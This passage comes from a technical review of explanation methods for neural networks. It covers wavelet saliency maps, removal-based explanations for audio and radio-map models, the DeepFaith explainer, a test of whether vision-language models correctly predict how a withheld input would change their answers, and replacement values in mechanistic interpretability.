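In the elephant example, a pixel map would give each point of the trunk one score. The wavelet map separates fine texture, contours and coarse edges at the same place, and all three contributed to the label. This addresses the complaint that a heatmap locates the evidence without identifying it.

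But the last factor in the formula doesn't depend on the model. The transform is linear and reversible, so anyone can calculate the wavelet gradient from the ordinary pixel gradient, and vice versa. The plain version of the method therefore only regroups information about the network that the pixel gradient already contained. Regrouping can still help a reader, as with the edge detector. Kasmi and colleagues state, however, that the choice of wavelet determines which structures the map highlights, so two analysts who choose different wavelets can get different maps from the same gradient.

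They report that their method matches or beats other gradient-based methods on all three kinds of data. They measure faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score.

### What a guitar sounds like to a classifier

Heiß and colleagues explained a network that recognises instruments from recordings of single notes. They described each recording by its frequencies from 20 to 8,000 hertz. Each frequency has a magnitude, the strength of the tone, and a phase, the point in its cycle where the tone starts. A generator trained on the recordings filled in whatever the mask removed.

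For one guitar note, the explanation kept the frequencies from 30 to 60 hertz, where only guitar recordings have a characteristic slope. For a bass note, it kept those from 100 to 230 hertz. It also marked many frequencies with almost no sound. Heiß and colleagues conclude that the network uses the absence of sound at those frequencies. A method that multiplied its scores by the signal would have hidden this.

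They then asked whether magnitude or phase mattered more for each instrument. The mask now had only two entries, one for all the magnitudes and one for all the phases, and the search averaged its loss over every recording of the instrument. The table shows five of the ten instruments.

| Instrument | Importance of magnitude | Importance of phase |
|---|---|---|
| Guitar | 0.0 | 0.999 |
| String | 1.0 | 0.0 |
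| Bass | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Organ | 0.829 | 1.0 |
| Mallet | 0.005 | 0.217 |

Heiß and colleagues found that phase scored about 1 for eight of the ten instruments, but magnitude also scored above 0.8 for four of those eight. Despite their claim that the network classifies most instruments largely by phase, phase clearly mattered more than magnitude only for guitar, flute, reed and keyboard.

These scores are the probabilities with which the search keeps each part. Suppose replacing the magnitudes of a guitar note changes the output by 10, replacing the phases changes it by 200, and replacing both changes it by 220. Heiß and colleagues added a penalty of 30 for each part kept. Keeping only the phases then gives a total of $10 + 30 = 40$, which is lower than the 60 for keeping both, so magnitude scores 0 and phase scores 1. With a penalty of 5, keeping both gives 10 and keeping only the phases gives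 15, so magnitude scores 1 too. A score of 0.0 therefore means that replacing the magnitudes changed the output by less than the penalty.

The penalty also explains the mallet result. If replacing everything changes the output by less than 30, the optimal solution is to keep nothing. Heiß and colleagues recognise this and say the penalty has to be adjusted from case to case.

An intermediate score, such as 0.829 for the organ, is harder to interpret. The average loss is linear in each of the two probabilities, so its minimum lies at 0 or 1 unless two options give exactly the same loss. The score may reflect an unfinished search or the approximation that the search used in place of strict yes-or-no masks, but it does not mean that magnitude is 83 per cent important.

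The slope that identified the guitar note seems to depend on magnitudes, yet magnitude scores 0.0 for guitars as a class. One possible reason is that the fill-in generator could infer the magnitudes from the phases and restore them, as the inpainter did with the rose hips.

### Which measurements reveal a missing building

Heiß and colleagues also explained a network that estimates radio reception at every point in a city. Its inputs are the positions of the transmitters, a map with some buildings missing, and the signal strength measured at a number of points. In one case it predicted a radio shadow behind a building that was missing from its map. It could have inferred the building from the weak signals measured there or from the pattern of the surrounding streets.

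This explanation is built from whole buildings and single measurements. The program starts with none and repeatedly adds the one that brings the estimate closest to the original. In Kolek and colleagues' version, the program compares the estimates only in a small area around the missing building, since that is what the user asked about.

Heiß and colleagues remove unselected buildings from the map. They tried either deleting unselected measurements or replacing them with estimates from a second network, which sees only the transmitters and the selected buildings. If the program has selected no buildings, the second network predicts reception as strong as in open country. The program then has to find the units that make the map darker, and it chose measurements in the shadow of the missing building. This suggests that the network inferred the building from weak readings.

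When the second network replaced only 2.5 per cent of the unselected measurements and the program deleted the rest, the explanation also included strong readings just in front of the building. Heiß and colleagues think the network used these to avoid predicting too large a building. The earlier explanation shows which measurements darken the map, while this one shows which measurements produce both its dark and its bright parts. An engineer who doesn't know which fill-in the program used can't tell which of the two an explanation shows.

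The second network does not sample from the conditional data distribution, though. It treats every unselected building as nonexistent, while a real city with three known buildings almost certainly has others. Its fill-ins are realistic in the sense that they are physically consistent with the altered map.

Kolek and colleagues also used the explanation to change the network. They wanted it to find missing buildings from measurements and not from street patterns, so during training they added the penalty

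$$\big\lVert f_J(x) - f_J(\tilde x)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $J$ is the area of the missing building and $\tilde x$ is the input without any buildings. The penalty is small if the estimate in that area stays the same when the map is empty. They illustrate the effect with a single example.

Neither research group tested the audio or radio explanations on users. The radio explanations are more likely to be meaningful, because a network planner would understand a reference to a building and could repeat a measurement. Most musicians would learn nothing from an audio explanation that gives phase an importance of 0.999.

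### What carries over and what doesn't

The rate-distortion idea works for images, sounds and radio maps. Almost everything else differs between the three.

| | Photographs (CartoonX) | Instruments, by frequency | Radio maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Wavelet coefficients | Magnitude and phase at each frequency | Buildings and measurements |
| Fill-in | Noise matched to each scale | Generator trained on recordings | Deletion, or a second network's estimates |
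| Measure of change | Probability of the label | Raw score of the label | Signal strength in a chosen area |
| Search | Gradient descent | Gradient descent on keeping probabilities | Adding one unit at a time |
| Penalty per unit | 3 | 50 | None |

The measure of change can decide whether a part matters. If a fill-in raises a classifier's raw scores for two classes from $(2, 1)$ to $(12, 11)$, the probabilities stay the same. The squared change is 100 for each raw score and 0 for each probability, so someone who measures raw scores would keep the removed part, while someone who measures probabilities would drop it.

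The conditional model takes the most work to replace for a new kind of data. An inpainter for photographs cannot complete a guitar note, so each kind of data needs its own generator and evidence that the generator produces fill-ins with the right probabilities. This is hard when data are rare or costly to collect. Heiß and colleagues gave the cost of radio data as a reason for relying on a model of the physics.

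The same general procedure can be used on every kind of data, but the validity of a particular explanation depends on choices that someone has to make and defend again for each kind. A good result on photographs is weak evidence that the choices made for sound were right.

### One design for images, text and tables

DeepFaith tries to reduce this work by training a network to produce the explanations. Guo and colleagues first run up to 14 existing methods on each input. They remove near-duplicates, discard explanations that score poorly on any of ten measures of faithfulness, and train a transformer to imitate the rest. As training goes on, they shift the objective towards directly rewarding the transformer when its scores for a set of parts rise and fall with the effect of removing that set. The parts are patches of an image, words or word pieces of a text, or columns of a table.

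They tested DeepFaith on 12 combinations of data and model, including retinal scans, film reviews, news articles and health records. For each combination, they ranked DeepFaith and the existing methods on the ten measures and averaged the ranks. DeepFaith had the best average in ten combinations and tied for first in the other two, both news tasks, with occlusion, which removes one word at a time and needs no training.

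This is the broadest comparison of its kind in the literature covered here, but it favours DeepFaith in several ways. The ten measures used to evaluate the result were also used to select the training examples, so a high score is not independent evidence. The same problem affects the trained attribution network of Schinagl and colleagues. LIME and Kernel SHAP were limited to ten altered copies of each input, far too few to determine a score for each of the 196 patches in an image.

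The published figures also contain an inconsistency. One of the ten measures averages how far the model's confidence falls as parts of the image disappear, and another averages the confidence that remains. Their sum should equal the model's confidence in the intact image, which doesn't depend on the explanation. For one classifier of ImageNet photographs, the sum lies between 0.741 and 0.744 for all 14 existing methods but is 0.783 for DeepFaith. Guo and colleagues may therefore have scored DeepFaith on different images or with different settings. Their detailed results for another ImageNet classifier are identical to those for a classifier of retinal scans, so readers can't repeat the check there.

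The design comes with a proof that if one set of scores best matches the effects of removal for every choice of removed parts, those scores are also optimal on all ten measures. But such scores may not exist. For example, if removing either of two words changes the output but removing both restores it, the pair would need a lower total score than either word alone. That is impossible because DeepFaith's scores cannot be negative.

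Once trained, DeepFaith takes about 3 milliseconds per photograph, compared with 121 for LIME, because it no longer runs the classifier. Not running the classifier is also a serious weakness. If an engineer replaced all the classifier's weights with random numbers, DeepFaith would return exactly the same maps until someone retrained it. It therefore fails the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues by design.

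Guo and colleagues call DeepFaith "domain-free", but here too only the general method carries over. They trained a separate explainer for each of the 12 combinations, with 4 to 12 layers and its own thresholds for selecting examples.

### Removing a word and removing a column

DeepFaith treats a text and a row of a table alike, as a list of $n$ parts. Removal works quite differently in the two.

In a table, as on the loan form, a removed column needs a replacement value. The average is a natural choice for income, but if the column holds a district number, the average may be a district that doesn't exist or one on the other side of the city. The analyst can instead draw a value from other rows, either ignoring the known columns (an interventional value) or taking them into account (a conditional value), and researchers dispute which to use.

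Many language models accept texts of any length, so a program can delete a word and close the gap without filling it in. The result is a new text with its own meaning, and whether it is on-distribution depends on the word deleted. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves "The film was good", a realistic sentence that says the opposite. Deleting "good" leaves "The film was not", which few reviews contain. Replacing the word with a blank symbol or a row of zeros keeps the other words in their places, but unless the model saw such blanks in training, the input is off-distribution, like an image with a black square pasted over part of it.

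A language model would do the conditional fill-in for text by guessing the missing word. In "The film was not ___", it would often guess "good", "funny" or another word of praise. The review would stay negative, so the word "good" would seem unimportant, just as the zebra's head did when a generator repainted it. The problem is easier to notice in text because anyone can read the guesses.

Columns also make a model easier to summarise, because each one means the same thing in every row. An analyst can average the scores for income over all applicants and report how much the model relies on income in general. The fifth word of a review has no fixed meaning, so an analyst summarising a model of text has to average over occurrences of the same word instead. Even then, "good" means something different after "not" than after "very".

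Deletion scores for text and tables are not comparable, even though the formula is the same, because each step removes a different share of the input. In most of the tests where Guo and colleagues set a step size, they removed ten words at a time from a text and one column at a time from a table. The tables had seven or eight columns, so one step removed at least an eighth of the input. In a 300-word news article, one step removed a thirtieth.

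### When a model explains what a missing picture would change

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and text, allow a much simpler kind of removal, in which the user leaves out the whole picture. The models can also explain their answers in words, which are easy to understand for any kind of data. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim tested in September 2026 whether such explanations are true.

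The researchers gave each model only one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster, and asked for the film's genres. In the same reply, the model had to predict what it would answer with both inputs and say whether the one it had was sufficient. The researchers then supplied both inputs and compared the new answer with the one the model had predicted. They tested ten models on four tasks, withholding each input in turn, which makes 80 combinations. The table shows the median over the 20 combinations for each task.

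| Task | The two inputs | Answers the model expected to change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genres of a film | Plot summary and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Parity of a function | The same problem as text and as image | 0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow in a network | The same problem as text and as image | 0% | 34.4% |
| Questions about driving scenes | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |

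In 78 of the 80 combinations, more answers changed than the model had predicted. In the other two, none changed.

The models' warnings of insufficient evidence were worth taking seriously but rare. When an answer about a film carried this warning, the other input changed the answer in a median of 77.6 per cent of cases. But only 13.9 per cent of the answers that changed had carried the warning.

The film result is partly due to a strict rule that counts adding a single genre to a list as a change. With a looser rule, the median was still 62.9 per cent. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so Javadov and colleagues repeated the comparison for the eight open models with the same prompt on both sides. The film figure was then 71.0 or 60.6 per cent, depending on the prompt, compared with the predicted 8.8 per cent. The main tests ran the models without extended reasoning. Two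 small models showed the same gap when they reasoned first, but the others, including the two commercial ones, have not been tested this way.

The two mathematical tasks are the most instructive. Both inputs contain the same information, so a model's explanation that the second one would change nothing is correct about the problem. But the model handles one version better than the other, so the explanation misdescribes the model. Conditional Shapley values can also describe the data correctly but not the model.

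The results on the driving questions were similar. Annotators had marked which camera view contains the answer. Among cases where an attribution picked out a single set of views, the models' explanations named the right set 97.3 per cent of the time, but the set that reproduced the model's answer was the right one only 86.9 per cent of the time. The models seem better at locating the evidence than at describing their own use of it, though this test had only 55 questions.

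The test is unusually general. It needs no fill-in or access to the model's parameters, and it measures change only by whether two answers are the same. It would work equally well for a sound recording or a table in a prompt. But because it treats each input as a single unit, it can't show which sentence of the plot summary mattered.

### Replacing the inner parts of a network

Javadov and colleagues note that their test shows what a model does but not how the model computes it. To find out how, researchers in mechanistic interpretability treat the inner parts of a network as the units of explanation. They remove a neuron or a larger component and see how the output changes. Every neural network has these units, whatever data it processes, so researchers don't seem to need to choose new ones for sound or text.

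The rest of the network still requires a number in place of the missing component's output, so the researcher has to choose a replacement value here too. Common choices are zero, the component's average over many inputs, and its value on another input chosen at random. Suppose a component outputs 10 for half of all photographs and 4 for the other half. The rest of the network returns the distance between this number and 7, so the final output is 3 for every photograph.

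| Replacement for a value of 10 | Number passed on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 7 |
| Average | 7 | 0 |
| Value from another photograph | 10 or 4 | 3 |

Replacing the component's value with zero makes the component seem to lower the output, while replacing it with the average makes it seem to raise the output. But no photograph ever makes the component pass on 0 or 7, so both values are off-distribution inputs to the rest of the network, just as a black square is an off-distribution input to the whole network. Only replacing the value with one from another photograph shows that the difference between 10 and 4 has no effect on the output.

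A replacement value taken from another photograph can also fail, because it may not fit with the network's other values. Suppose two components always pass on the same number as each other, either 10 or 4, and the rest of the network returns the difference between them. The output is always 0. If a researcher replaces one component's number with its value from another photograph, the two numbers differ half the time and the output becomes 6 or −6. An engineer may want to know that the network compares the two components, but this comparison never affects the output for a real photograph.

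The remedy for images was to draw the missing part from its conditional distribution. This can fail inside a network, because the earlier layers determine a component's value exactly. If those layers are unchanged, the only value that can be drawn is the original one, so every component would seem to have no effect. To learn what a component does, a researcher has to create a combination of values that the network would not produce by itself, and then argue that the network's reaction is still informative.

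Roy and colleagues dealt with this by training the network on such combinations. Their example is an agent in a simulated building with four ducks, each carrying a tag such as "dax" or "kleeg". The agent is rewarded for finding the duck it is told to collect, so it has to remember which duck has which tag. A second network, the decoder, predicts the location of each tag from the agent's memory. A correct prediction shows that the memory contains this information, but not that the agent uses it.

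Roy and colleagues therefore feed the report back to the agent and, during training, sometimes replace its memory with an earlier state from the same episode, so it has to rely on the report to learn what has happened since. After training, a researcher can change the report and check whether the agent goes to the room named in the false report. They call this causal faithfulness. Feeding the report back without replacing the memory did not measurably improve causal faithfulness.

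An old memory combined with a new report would normally be off-distribution. Training makes the combination familiar, much as ResNet-50 handled black squares better after training on them. Roy and colleagues concede that the agent now depends on the report at every step, so the method alters the system it explains. A team building its own agent may accept that, but the method cannot explain a finished network without changing it.
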